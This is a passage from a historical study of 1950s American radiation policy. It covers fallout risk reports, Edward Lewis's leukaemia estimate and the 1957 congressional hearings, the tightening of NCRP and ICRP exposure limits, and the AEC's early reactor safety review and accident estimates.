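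The geneticists estimated how much radiation an average American's reproductive cells would receive by the age of thirty. Natural sources would give 4.3 r and medical X-rays about 3 r. Fallout would give about 0.1 r if testing continued at the rate of the previous five years, with a possible range of 0.02 to 0.5 r. The geneticists thought a dose of between 30 and 80 r would probably double the natural mutation rate. At 0.1 r, fallout would therefore add between an eighth and a third of one percent to that rate.

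The committee recommended that exposure from all man-made sources should average no more than 10 r per person by the age of thirty. By the same arithmetic, a population that reached this limit could have 12 to 33 percent more mutations. The limit was therefore a judgement about how much harm a society could accept, and the committee also insisted that all exposure be kept as low as possible. X-rays already accounted for about a third of the allowance, and the scientists wanted doctors and dentists to give fewer.

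The pathologists found that some children had absorbed measurable strontium-90, about a thousandth of the amount permitted for radiation workers. They concluded that the strontium was "not a current threat" but could become one if contamination rose substantially.

The Academy's scientists also looked at nuclear power, which hardly anyone in the fallout debate had asked about. The National Academy of Sciences (1956) warned in a draft of its press release that the accumulated waste of a worldwide atomic power industry might contain more radiation than an atomic war would release. It recommended that reactors near populated areas be sealed against the escape of radioactive material in an accident. The scientists considered a major accident "highly unlikely in a properly designed reactor", and they did not think radiation had to stop the industry from growing.

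Here fear of fallout did lead, through a scientific study, to published advice on reactor safety. But the advice changed less than it might seem. The AEC's staff noted that the country already required containment for all but small research reactors. They added that, before Bravo, the agency had been more aware of the danger to the public from an accident at one of its large production reactors than from fallout.

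On the same day, the British Medical Research Council published its own report, which the prime minister had ordered in March 1955. According to Laucht (2015), in *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate*, a study of Britain's atomic scientists, the Cabinet had separate memoranda on the report and on nuclear tests, both dated 1 June 1956. The report was therefore already a matter for test policy before it was published.

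Historians differ on whether the British were more cautious than the Americans. Mazuzan and Walker describe the conclusions as similar, and the AEC's staff found "good agreement" on everything except some of the strontium-90 data. Others have called the British report more conservative. The recommended limits partly support the second view. The British committee wanted to limit the whole population's man-made exposure to twice the natural background. By the figures the AEC's staff quoted, background in Britain was about 3 r in thirty years, so the British limit was about 6 r, compared with the American 10 r. The British also warned that heavier hydrogen bomb testing could, within the lifetime of some people then living, bring radiation close to levels that would harm a small number of people. But both committees set the same limit of 50 r by the age of thirty for individuals, and the AEC's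 reviewers thought the British had understated the evidence that radiation shortens life. The British seem to have been more cautious about fallout, but it is doubtful that they were on other questions.

Strauss publicly praised the Academy's study, and his staff privately summarized it for Stassen as "totally reassuring" about weapons tests. That summary fairly described the finding on current fallout but left out the geneticists' view, reported elsewhere in the same analysis, that all exposure of the reproductive cells was harmful.

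### Lewis's leukaemia paper

Neither report estimated how many cancers a small dose might cause. Lewis published an estimate for leukaemia in *Science* on 17 May 1957. He had worked on it in his spare time, alongside his research on fruit flies, and had at first thought a straight-line relation between dose and leukaemia unlikely.

Instead of extrapolating from animals, he compared four groups of people who had received radiation. The first was the survivors of the atomic bombs, whose doses he estimated from their distance from the explosion. Two were groups of patients: adults with arthritis of the spine, and infants whom doctors had irradiated for an enlarged thymus gland. The last was American radiologists, who had absorbed small amounts over many years. In each group he divided the extra cases of leukaemia by the estimated dose. The answers were close to one another, at about two cases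 a year for every million people per rad. (The rad is a unit of absorbed dose, roughly equal to a roentgen for X-rays and gamma rays.)

Lewis argued that leukaemia cases would rise in proportion to dose if radiation caused the disease by mutation. If a threshold existed, people with low doses should have had fewer cases than this relationship predicted, and he found no sign of that. The radiologists were especially important to the argument because their risk per rad was similar to that of the bomb survivors, although they had received their doses slowly.

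Edward Lewis's evidence was much weaker at low doses. He had only one small set of data below 100 rem, and he told Congress so. Graham DuShane, the editor of *Science*, was less careful. He wrote in an editorial in the same issue as Lewis's paper that it was now possible to calculate "within narrow limits" how many deaths from leukaemia any increase in fallout would cause.

Two scientists at AEC laboratories published criticisms of Lewis's analysis in 1958. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge, objected that Lewis had used one curve of dose against distance for both Japanese cities, although the two bombs were of different types. He also pointed out that Lewis had described 90 percent confidence limits as 95 percent. Austin Brues, a radiation biologist at Argonne, noted that the survivors in Lewis's low-dose group who developed leukaemia had also suffered acute radiation sickness. They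 had probably received at least 100 rad, not the roughly 50 that Lewis assumed, so Lewis had even less evidence about low doses than he thought. Brues also argued that a straight-line relation between dose and cancer was improbable if cancer required more than one event in a cell.

These would be serious objections if Lewis had claimed to prove there was no threshold, but he made no such claim. Kimball conceded this near the end of his article, and added that anyone who used the same data to establish a threshold would face similar criticism. Lewis believed that the AEC had prompted both men to criticize him. Caron's account of this relies on Lewis's recollection more than forty years later, so it should be treated only as Lewis's suspicion. The AEC was also funding some of Lewis's other research.

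Nobody could settle the matter because, by Lewis's own estimate, the effect of a low dose was too small to detect. About 11,400 Americans a year were dying of leukaemia, or roughly 70 in every million. If a million people each received 10 rad, his estimate would predict 20 more cases a year, or 90 in all. Chance alone makes a count of 70 vary by about 8 in either direction (the square root of 70), so 20 extra cases would probably show. If they each received 1 rad, the expected total would be 72, which nobody could distinguish from chance variation. To detect the effect of 1 rad, which was more than the fallout dose, researchers would have needed to follow something like 70 million people for a year, all with the same known dose.

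Libby had argued that Denver, where people receive twice as much cosmic radiation as at sea level, had no epidemic of cancer. But a mile of altitude adds only about 1 r in thirty years. On Lewis's figures, this would raise the number of leukaemia cases in a city of half a million from 35 a year to about 36. The absence of an epidemic in Denver was therefore not evidence against either view.

*Radiation Leukemogenesis. An Analysis of the Problem*, a later review in the *American Journal of Medicine*, supports both Lewis's number and his critics' reservations. For single doses of about 100 r or more, the review estimates the risk at one to two leukemia cases a year per million people per rad and finds an approximately linear relation between dose and risk. It considers the data inadequate for prediction at lower doses.

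In 2025 and 2026 the ICRP and NCRP, the expert committees that recommend exposure limits, still used the linear model as a prudent basis for protection at the lowest doses. This is a weaker claim than saying that every small dose has been shown to cause cancer. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation advises against Pauling's method of multiplying very low doses by very large populations to forecast deaths. Some scientists reject the linear model altogether and argue that data on the bomb survivors point to a threshold for leukaemia. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the model, but this was a government decision, not one made by a scientific body.

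### The hearings of 1957

Ten days after Lewis's paper appeared, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opened eight days of hearings on fallout. Its chairman was Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who had left high school without a diploma and run a menswear shop. He had backed the hydrogen bomb but often criticized the AEC, and Strauss privately called him "the part-time nuclear physicist and haberdasher".

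The witnesses agreed that genetic damage had no threshold but disagreed about cancer. At a round table on 3 June, they disputed both the biology and what policy should assume until it was settled. H. L. Friedell, a professor of medicine, reasoned that the body must be able to neutralise small amounts of radiation as it does small amounts of other poisons. Lewis answered that the Japanese data did not fit this. Ernest Pollard, a Yale biophysicist, favoured basing policy on the linear view because little would be lost if a threshold turned out to exist, while people who had wrongly counted on one would be "in trouble". Shields Warren thought policy should follow the most probable account, which he believed was that a threshold existed.

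Warren also held Lewis to a stricter standard than he applied to the official limits. He would not accept as established that natural radiation caused some leukaemia. When Senator Clinton Anderson asked whether the permitted level of strontium-90 was also an educated guess, Warren first said no and then agreed that it was.

Lewis took the average dose from fallout as 0.001 r a year and told the committee to expect about ten leukaemia deaths a year in the United States if testing continued at the current rate. Thirty years of that dose comes to 0.03 r, and two cases per million people per roentgen then gives nine or ten in a population of 160 million. He called this "an exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, but added that "it does correspond to somebody". However, he calculated that the official safe level of strontium-90, 100 sunshine units, would raise the incidence of leukaemia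 by 5 to 10 percent, or between 500 and 1,000 cases, if it were reached in everyone's bones.

AEC officials often compared the risk of fallout with that of driving a car or swimming in the ocean. Sturtevant objected that people choose to drive and swim, whereas nobody had any choice about fallout. Better data could not have removed this objection, because a person can reasonably accept a large risk for something he wants and still object to a much smaller one that somebody else imposes on him. Libby left this difference out of his comparisons, even where his numbers were right. His best answer was that testing protected the whole free world, but this did not address Livingston's objection about people in other countries.

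### "Play it down"

Several scientists at the hearings criticised the way the AEC had presented the facts. Muller complained of "prolonged official reluctance" to admit that small doses carried a risk. He did not want the tests to stop for that reason, but he thought the government should admit the damage and then argue that the tests were worth it, because people who discovered the facts for themselves would stop trusting officials.

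Ralph Lapp, the physicist who had worked out Bravo's fallout pattern before the AEC published it, quoted the agency's own spokesmen against it. In 1955 one had said that fallout would have to increase "by a million" to cause harm, and Libby had said that exposure could be fifteen thousand times greater without harming the people exposed. Libby may have taken his figure from the yearly limit for radiation workers at the time, 15 r, which is fifteen thousand times 0.001 r. By Lewis's estimate, a single year's dose of 15 r to 160 million people would cause about 4,800 extra cases of leukaemia in each following year. Libby's statement was defensible only if a threshold existed, but he had not stated that condition.

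Walter Selove, a physicist who spoke for the Federation of American Scientists, thought the AEC would be inclined to understate the danger of weapons tests because it had to develop the weapons as well as judge the danger, a bias that could arise without anyone being dishonest. He wanted an independent group to judge the danger instead.

After the hearings, Holifield accused the AEC in the *Saturday Review* of delaying the release of fallout data and using it selectively, and said its party line was "play it down". He gave the same reason as Selove, that an adverse judgement on testing could conflict with the agency's main mission.

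The evidence for this charge is good but mixed. The spokesmen's statements were more confident than the science justified, and the exclusion of Muller in 1955 looks like an attempt to avoid an awkward witness. But several scientists who criticised the AEC also praised it for publishing its measurements and funding independent research without pressing for convenient results. The agency's bias seems to have affected how it interpreted the data more than the data themselves.

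Libby denied that the AEC had misled anyone. He admitted that security had sometimes delayed publication, but said the agency had since released all its significant information except certain facts about intelligence and weapons design. He also accepted that research on the biological effects had fallen behind research on the physics. But he maintained that the hazards were "relatively small", and that whether they were tolerable was a political question that science could not answer. He argued that the country needed new weapons to survive and could not develop them without tests, so it had to accept a small risk from fallout until there was a disarmament agreement.

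Much of this was compatible with what Muller had asked for. But it came from a commissioner whose agency built the bombs and whose spokesmen had claimed for two years that there was no risk to weigh. Anderson complained that groups of scientists contradicted each other, and he wondered how to find a jury that would give "some sort of answer that the common people can trust". Eight members of Congress asked Eisenhower for a new national institute to study radiation, and some scientists wanted the U.S. Geological Survey to assess it. Either change would have taken the judgement of radiation hazards away from the agency that also licensed reactors.

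## How radiation exposure limits were tightened, 1934 to 1961

The AEC interpreted the fallout data itself but took its exposure limits from the recommendations of the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP), a private American group of experts that usually agreed with the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Between 1934 and 1961, the limit for radiation workers fell from about 30 rem a year to 5, and people who did not work with radiation got their own limits for the first time. Public alarm about fallout began only in 1954, so it could not have caused the earlier changes.

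### The committees and the tolerance dose

An international congress of radiologists founded the ICRP in 1928, and American medical societies and X-ray manufacturers founded the NCRP the next year, both under other names. Neither committee had legal authority. Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, chaired the NCRP and also sat on the ICRP.

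In 1934 the committees recommended numerical limits for the first time. They called the limit a "tolerance dose" and considered it generally safe for a person in normal health. The Americans chose 0.1 r a day for the whole body and the international committee chose 0.2 r. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the two had rounded similar figures differently. The National Committee on Radiation Protection's 1954 handbook, *Permissible Dose from External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, adds that Europeans measured the dose at the skin, where the body scatters some radiation back, while Americans measured it in air. In practice the two limits were nearly the same. The wartime atomic bomb project adopted the American figure for its workers.

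After the war the NCRP added members from the AEC, the armed forces and the Public Health Service. It accepted travel money from the AEC and, over the objections of some members, told the agency in advance what its new limits were likely to be. But when the AEC asked in 1947 to review a handbook on X-ray protection for secret information, the committee refused because the agency had no jurisdiction over X-rays.

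### The first reduction

After its reorganisation in 1946, the NCRP replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose", largely because of genetic evidence from fruit flies. It defined the new term as a dose that "in the light of present knowledge, is not expected to cause appreciable bodily injury". The chance of injury had to be so low that an average person would readily accept it, but the committee acknowledged that doses below the limit could still cause harm.

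In June 1948 an NCRP subcommittee agreed to halve the limit to 0.3 r a week and to apply it to the blood-forming organs. Older workers could receive twice as much because they were less likely to have children. The subcommittee included the geneticist Hermann Muller and H. L. Friedell, who argued for a threshold at the 1957 hearings.

The subcommittee favored a lower limit even though the NCRP reported no harm among workers who had stayed within 0.1 r a day. *Maximum Permissible Dose*, part of an Army medical course, states that wartime research had essentially upheld the old limit. But nobody had yet observed workers exposed within that limit for a lifetime, and experiments on mice and rats suggested a smaller margin of safety than the committee had assumed. More of the population was also working with radiation, and new high-energy machines delivered larger doses to internal organs.

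Researchers had found that large doses of radiation shortened the lives of mice and rats. Extending these results to lower doses suggested that exposure near 0.1 r a day would also shorten life appreciably. The committee could not tell whether this extrapolation was justified, but because it could not rule out the same effect in people, it treated the results as a reason to lower the limit.

The handbook's preface dates the NCRP's decision on the new figure to June 1948, and the ICRP adopted the main recommendations in 1950. The new figure and the adoption of "maximum permissible dose" could both look like responses to fallout because the NCRP formally published the figure only on 24 September 1954, almost seven months after the Bravo test, and the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) gives 1954 as the year the committee adopted "maximum permissible dose".

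The first limit for large groups outside the workplace also predates the Bravo test. In 1953 the ICRP recommended limiting exposures that affected many people to a tenth of the worker's limit, because of the genetic risk and the possibility of accidents. The NCRP set the same limit for people under eighteen but refused to extend it to everyone, because it did not want to appear to have one standard of protection for workers and another for the public.

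### Five rem a year

In April 1956 the ICRP cut the worker's limit from 15 rem a year to 5, to conform with the National Academy of Sciences' study, which was to appear in June with a limit of 50 r by the age of thirty. A worker who started at twenty and received the new limit every year would reach that total at thirty, whereas the old limit would have allowed it to be passed in less than three and a half years. The ICRP also capped the accumulated dose at 50 rem by the age of thirty, 100 by forty and 200 by sixty, which comes to 5 rem for each year after thirty.

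The NCRP issued similar advice in January 1957 and a final version in April 1958. Some members thought a fixed annual limit too rigid, so the committee made 5 rem an average and allowed up to 12 in one year if a worker's records showed that he had previously received less than the average. For example, a man who had received 3 rem a year for four years could receive 12 in the fifth, because his total of 24 would still be below the 25 allowed over five years. The committee described doses that high as permissible but not usual.

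The NCRP now recommended a limit of 0.5 rem a year, a tenth of the worker's limit, for people who lived or worked near a source of radiation but outside the areas its operator controlled. In 1959 both committees added a limit on the average dose to the whole population of about 0.17 rem a year, one-thirtieth of the worker's limit.

An average makes sense for genetic harm in particular. The National Committee on Radiation Protection had explained that the effect on future generations depends on the total number of damaged genes in the population, not on how many people carry them. Over thirty years, 0.17 rem a year adds up to 5 rem, slightly more than the 4.3 r that the Academy expected from natural sources.

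The table converts the limits to rem a year, assuming fifty working weeks, with six days in each for the daily limit.

| Limit | People covered | Recommended by | Arithmetic | Rem a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 r a day | Workers | American committee, 1934 | 0.1 × 6 × 50 | 30 |
| 0.3 r a week | Workers | NCRP, agreed 1948; ICRP, 1950 | 0.3 × 50 | 15 |
| One-tenth of 0.3 r a week | Large groups | ICRP, 1953 | 15 ÷ 10 | 1.5 |
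| 5 rem a year | Workers | ICRP, 1956; NCRP, 1957 and 1958 | None needed | 5 |
| One-tenth of 5 rem | Members of the public near a source | NCRP, 1957 and 1958 | 5 ÷ 10 | 0.5 |
| One-thirtieth of 5 rem | Whole population, as an average | ICRP and NCRP, 1959 | 5 ÷ 30 | 0.17 |

### How advice became law

The AEC had applied the NCRP's limits in its own plants since 1947. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to write legally binding rules for private licensees.

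The AEC published draft radiation standards for comment in July 1955. They used the NCRP's limit of 0.3 r a week for workers and set a tenth of that for members of the public whom a licensee's operations might affect. The NCRP did not recommend such a limit for the public in general until 1957. The draft appeared five months after the AEC's report on fallout, so public alarm may have had some influence. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had also just required the AEC to protect the public from private reactors, and that would have been reason enough.

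The rules took effect in February 1957 with their numbers unchanged, although the NCRP had announced its lower limit the month before. The AEC proposed the new figures in April 1959. It received "a very substantial number" of comments, and many commenters argued that the reduction was unnecessary, but it made no major change to the numbers. It issued the rules in July 1960, and they took effect on 1 January 1961.

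Nearly five years had passed since the ICRP's decision, and the worst of the alarm over fallout was over. Strontium-90 levels had fallen sharply by the autumn of 1959, and the nuclear powers had stopped testing. An agency responding directly to public fear would probably have acted sooner. The delay mattered less than it might have because, by Libby's account, the AEC was already working within the new limit.

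### The Federal Radiation Council

In 1959 public concern changed how the government handled radiation. The three nuclear powers had carried out a record number of tests in 1958 before the moratorium, and the fallout came down over the following months. Strontium-90 in New York City's soil was seven times its 1954 level. Some samples of Minnesota wheat exceeded the recommended maximum concentration, although the state's average did not. A Miami mother of three asked how the AEC could "keep saying that there is no danger."

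In March Senator Anderson released letters showing that the Defense Department and the AEC disagreed about how long fallout stayed in the stratosphere. The department estimated two years. The AEC had said seven, but its own commissioner, Libby, now thought four. He maintained that the difference had little effect on the hazard. He was right about strontium-90, since about 95 percent of it remains after two years and 85 percent after seven, but the difference matters much more for isotopes that decay faster.

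A few days later an advisory committee to the surgeon general recommended giving the Public Health Service "ultimate authority" over radiation safety. It called the AEC's combination of promotion and regulation "unwise". The law let the AEC regulate materials from nuclear fission but left X-rays and natural radium to the states. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Kenneth Roberts introduced a bill to carry out the committee's proposal.

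Eisenhower asked his Budget Bureau for a plan. The bureau concluded that some change was needed to restore public confidence because the AEC had been accused of a conflict of interest. It was reluctant to give primary authority to the Public Health Service because the future of radiation would then depend on officials whose main concern was health, so it proposed a council to advise the president. Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council by executive order on 14 August 1959, and Congress wrote it into law in September.

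The secretary of health, education, and welfare chaired the council, whose members included the secretaries of commerce, defense and labor and the chairman of the AEC. Eisenhower also had the health department interpret radiation data for the public, partly to "reassure the public as to the objectivity of Government announcements". The AEC kept its basic duties, and its new chairman, John McCone, told his staff that the changes would have "no effect on any activities presently being undertaken by AEC".

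The Federal Radiation Council gave its first guidance in May 1960. Its numbers for external radiation matched those of the NCRP and ICRP, but it replaced "maximum permissible dose" with "Radiation Protection Guide". The council's *Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1960) defines the guide as a dose that nobody should exceed "without careful consideration of the reasons for doing so". The council also told agencies to keep doses as far below the guide as practicable. The guidance covered only peacetime uses of radiation and left out major nuclear accidents, so it did not help anyone decide whether a reactor was safe enough to build.

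The council, created in response to fear of fallout, had one full-time member of staff and could not compel other agencies to follow its advice. Its guidance applied to "normal peacetime operations", and Joint Committee members could not get a clear answer on whether that included fallout from weapons tests. Holifield wondered aloud whether there was any real reason to have the council.

### Public clamor and expert judgement

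The change from tolerance to permissible dose, the halving of the limit in 1948 and the ICRP's public limit of 1953 all came before the Bravo test, so fear of fallout cannot explain them. The larger reduction, from 15 rem to 5, came after it. Mazuzan and Walker find that scientific considerations, especially the Academy's findings, influenced both committees at that point, but that "public clamor" did too.

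The phrase is a quotation, and it may well come from someone close to the committee, since for this passage they cite congressional hearings and two histories by Taylor himself. That would make it better evidence than a critic's accusation, because experts have little to gain by admitting that they listened to the public.

Taylor denied that the old limits had been dangerous. He said there was no evidence that they had harmed any worker, and that most workers received much less than even the new limits allowed. He said the limits were lowered because the use of atomic energy was growing and scientists agreed that exposure should be as low as possible.

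His first argument is weaker than it sounds, because if most workers were far below the limit, their health is little evidence that the limit was safe. If 10,000 people had each received 15 rem a year for ten years, then by Edward Lewis's estimate they would have about three extra cases of leukaemia a year, on top of a normal rate of fewer than one, and somebody would probably notice. At 1 rem a year there would be one extra case every five years, which nobody could detect.

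Taylor's explanation for the reductions is more persuasive because it also fits the 1948 decision. The committee had seen no injuries then, too, and it lowered the limit partly because more people were working with radiation, at a time when there was no public clamor over fallout. Taylor was not neutral, however. In *The Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1972), he was still defending the AEC against what he called "unwarranted attack". But he could be right that the old limits had harmed nobody, even if public pressure had helped to lower them.

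The committees would probably have reduced the limit eventually, even without public fear. The NCRP's subcommittee had already discussed the average dose to the whole population in December 1952, and its geneticists were to prepare a report. Fear probably affected the timing and perhaps the size of the cut, since Strauss requested the Academy's study largely because of public concern and the ICRP took its figure from that study. The 5-rem limit is therefore partly a result of fear, though scientists chose the number on genetic grounds.

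Public criticism probably hurried the NCRP into accepting a population limit in 1959. Early that year the ICRP recommended a strict limit on the public's intake of isotopes such as strontium-90. The NCRP published its own report in April without one, and newspapers and politicians attacked it. A *Washington Post* reporter accused the NCRP of protecting the weapons programme, which Taylor denied. Within months the NCRP had accepted the one-thirtieth average, although its own study of the question was unfinished. The American members of the ICRP had supported a population limit from the start, so the idea did not come from the critics.

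The limits for strontium-90 are the best evidence against the claim that fear made the rules stricter. In 1959, at the height of the alarm, both committees doubled the amount they allowed workers, to make it consistent with their calculations for other isotopes that collect in bone. An AEC official told McCone that the NCRP seemed to have ignored "the relative importance which strontium 90 has assumed in the public mind".

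In September 1961, the month the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, Kennedy approved Federal Radiation Council guidance that set the public limit for strontium-90 at three times the NCRP's. Strontium-90 had alarmed the public more than any other isotope, but new studies had shown that less of it reached bone than experts had thought. The same guidance cut the limit for iodine-131, which scientists had studied much less, to a third of the earlier level in air and a seventh in water, because new data showed a greater danger to children's thyroids.

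The NCRP also resisted pressure later. In January 1971, after a ten-year study, the NCRP (1971) announced that it saw no basis for "any drastic reductions", despite what Taylor called "the current urgings of a few critics". But this pressure was much weaker than the national alarm of 1959.

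## Why reactors were reviewed before any commercial accident

Radiation limits governed what a nuclear plant could release in normal operation. In 1947, seven years before the Bravo test, the AEC began the separate task of preventing accidents. Fear of fallout therefore cannot have started reactor review. It might still have kept the review going, but so might cautious experts, companies worried about liability, or members of Congress who distrusted the AEC.

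### Review before Bravo

In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, which Teller chaired for six years. The committee reported to the AEC's general manager and was unpopular. Teller's friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention" and teased him about working in the AEC's "Brake Department". According to Mazuzan and Walker, the commissioners valued the committee's technical advice but would not let it decide how to balance safety against the rest of the AEC's programme.

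In 1950 the AEC added a second committee to consider where reactors should go, taking account of nearby population, property values, water and earthquakes. By 1951 it required a report on the hazards of each planned reactor. In July 1953 it merged the two committees into a permanent one, the ACRS. All of this happened before most Americans had heard of fallout, and the experts did most of the work in secret.

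| Date | Reactor review | Fallout and the public |
|---|---|---|
| June 1947 | AEC sets up the Reactor Safeguard Committee | |
| 1951 | AEC requires hazards reports on planned reactors | |
| May 1953 | AEC staff draft a law to allow private reactors | Fallout reaches St. George, Utah |
| 17 February 1954 | Eisenhower asks Congress for the new law | |
| 1 March 1954 | | Castle Bravo |
| May–June 1954 | Joint Committee holds hearings on the bill | |
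| 30 August 1954 | Eisenhower signs the Atomic Energy Act | |
| February 1955 | Joint Committee members urge quick, simple licensing | AEC publishes its report on fallout |
| August 1956 | AEC grants the Lake Erie permit | Fallout is an issue in the presidential campaign |
| March 1957 | AEC publishes its estimate of the worst reactor accident | |
| May 1957 | | 52% in a poll call fallout a "real danger" |
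| September 1957 | Congress reforms licensing and limits liability | |

Eisenhower asked for the new law twelve days before Bravo. He wanted private companies to build reactors, which the 1946 Act prohibited, and he asked Congress to let the AEC set "minimum safety and security regulations" for fissionable material. The Joint Committee's counsel, George Norris, took the licensing provisions, including the two-step licence for reactors, almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed radio stations.

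Licensing also had a military purpose, because reactor fuel could be useful for bombs. The AEC's staff decided which machines needed a licence partly by how much plutonium or enriched uranium they could produce or use. The cut-off was a hundred grams a year, because the agency's experts thought larger amounts might harm national security or public health. The government would therefore have wanted some control over who owned a reactor even if nobody had worried about radiation.

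The Joint Committee held its hearings from early May to mid-June 1954, after Bravo, so its members could have connected the bill with the news from the Pacific. They argued instead about the chairman's powers, patents and who should own the fuel. Mazuzan and Walker find little discussion of health and safety in the legislative history. The House and Senate reports on the bill stated that wider participation in nuclear power "need not bring with it attendant hazards" to the public. This record is strong evidence against the claim that alarm over fallout produced the licensing law.

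Fear of the bomb did influence the law in a different way. Eisenhower and others were in a hurry to develop nuclear power partly because they wanted to show that atomic energy could do some good in the world. The fear therefore helped create an industry that would need licensing, but it did not make Congress worry much about that industry's safety.

### How to judge an accident that has not happened

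With no accident to study, reviewers could estimate how fast a reactor makes fission products from its heat output, because each fission releases about the same amount of heat. Splitting a pound of uranium-235 yields about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat. A reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts produces 12 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it makes about 1.2 pounds of fission products daily. The Hiroshima bomb released roughly 17 million kilowatt-hours, so the reactor would make as many fission products as the bomb did in about a day and a half.

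The reviewers also had to decide how far away people should live. An early rule of thumb, usually credited to Teller's committee, set the distance in miles at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a reactor producing 500 megawatts (500,000 kilowatts) of heat, that is about 7 miles, which encloses about 157 square miles. Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the rule amounted to a fifth of an acre for every kilowatt. The AEC had that much empty land in Idaho and Washington State, but a company that wanted to sell electricity to a city would have had trouble finding it.

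The rule considered only power and distance, so a company gained nothing by putting a reactor in a strong building. By the time the AEC issued its site criteria in 1962, it had a way to give credit for the building. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) explained the method for the AEC.

Reviewers first imagined the "maximum credible accident", the believable accident with the worst consequences. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a complete break in a major cooling pipe. The water flashes into steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fission products keep giving off heat, and the fuel can melt if the emergency sprays also fail. Three barriers separate the fission products from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. In this accident the first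 two fail, and the building holds except for a small leak.

The AEC's staff assumed that in an accident, all the radioactive noble gases, half of the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 percent of the solid fission products would escape into the building. Together these made up about 15 percent of the total radioactivity. Half of the escaped iodine would stick to surfaces, and the rest would leak out with the air at 0.1 percent a day. On these assumptions, about one part in 48,000 of the reactor's iodine would leak outside in the first two hours. If the building had failed completely, a quarter of the iodine could have escaped, 12,000 times as much. The conclusion that a reactor was safe enough for its site therefore depended heavily on the building.

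The reviewer calculated the dose at various distances and used it to draw boundaries. The owner had to control an "exclusion area" large enough that a person standing at its edge for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine. Around this was a zone with few enough residents to evacuate or otherwise protect. The same dose limits applied to a person who stayed at the zone's outer edge for the entire time the radioactive cloud took to pass. The nearest sizeable town had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge, and a very large city might have to be farther.

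The yearly limit that the NCRP had recommended for people living near a plant was one-fiftieth of 25 rem. DiNunno and colleagues took the 25 rem figure from the NCRP's advice on a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, and denied that it was acceptable for the public. They meant it for comparing sites, and assumed that a major accident was extremely improbable. By Edward Lewis's estimate, if 10,000 people received 25 rem each, one more of them would develop leukaemia every two years.

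The 1962 criteria can hardly be called a tightening. The staff wanted their calculation to give distances "generally consistent with current siting practices", and they added the separate rule for towns after finding that it roughly fitted several projects they had already evaluated. They admitted that the results were approximations, sometimes poor ones, but thought they erred on the side of safety. For example, they gave no credit for sprays and filters, which could have cut the iodine by a further factor of ten to a thousand. The main change was that a company could now make up for a shorter distance with better engineering, as long as the AEC believed the company's figures for the building.

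Review of commercial reactors came before any commercial accident, but after 1955 reviewers were responding to real failures in test and military reactors as well as imagined ones. At the AEC's Idaho test station, scientists deliberately caused a violent power surge in a small boiling-water reactor, which melted part of its core, and confirmed that steam stopped the reaction. An experimental breeder reactor at the same station partly melted in November 1955. In October 1957 a fire in a British reactor at Windscale, which made plutonium for weapons, spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities threw away milk. In January 1961 an accident at an Army reactor in Idaho killed three men.

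### The estimate of the worst accident

The AEC study of the worst possible reactor accident became known as WASH-740, its report number, or the Brookhaven report, after the laboratory that did the work. The scientists started from the radioactive material that would escape, much as in a fallout calculation, and worked out the harm it would cause. According to the Environment & Society Portal's short online entry *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. A 1965 update raised these figures to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion.

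The study contained much less information on how likely the accident was. Some of the experts the AEC consulted refused to give a number because they thought any figure for something so uncertain would be meaningless. Others gave numbers but admitted that they were equally unsure. All of them agreed that the probability was "exceedingly small", but that could cover a very wide range. As a hypothetical example, a chance of one in a million a year would mean an average of 0.0034 deaths a year for each reactor, and a chance of one in ten thousand would mean 0.34. A country planning a hundred reactors would have to treat these two cases very differently, and nobody in 1957 knew which was closer to the truth.

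The fallout dispute was about small doses that people were certainly receiving, whereas in the reactor study the dose could be very large, but it was doubtful that anyone would ever receive it. People who learned only the estimated number of deaths could reasonably be frightened. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the report caused considerable public concern and protests against nuclear energy. If so, the review process itself caused some of the public's fear of reactors, although much of the protest probably came years later.

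Companies had worried about accidents before the AEC published these figures. In 1954 Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee that accidents were possible "no matter how careful anyone in the atomic energy business may try to be". He wanted private insurers to cover as much as they could and the government to cover the rest, to protect both the industry and "innocent people". Government and industry leaders generally agreed that a lack of insurance could stop private nuclear power.

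The liability explanation does not depend on public opinion. But McCune was asking for financial protection, and his evidence does not show that industry wanted strict rules. When the AEC showed its draft regulations to industry groups in March 1955, all of them opposed government licensing of the people who would operate the reactors. Fear of liability explains why Congress passed an insurance law in 1957, but it explains less about why review was strict. It does not explain the 1947 committee, since the government insured itself at the time.

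### Pressure for less regulation

The AEC's leaders worried at least as much about too many rules as about too few. Libby's 1955 warning against "unnecessary regulation" reflected a common view in the agency. That April, when the AEC created its first full-time staff for evaluating reactor hazards, he asked whether the change would slow reactor development. The general manager, Kenneth Nichols, answered that development might stall without it. The ACRS, whose members were part-time, had held seven full meetings in about a year, while its predecessor had met only twenty times in six years. So the AEC enlarged its safety staff partly to avoid delays in licensing.

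Harold Price, the lawyer who organised the AEC's licensing work, persuaded the commissioners to drop detailed requirements for guarding and accounting for reactor fuel. He argued that companies would protect material "more valuable than gold" out of self-interest. Strauss objected that an enemy might want the fuel for reasons other than money, but gave way when Nichols warned about interfering with private business.

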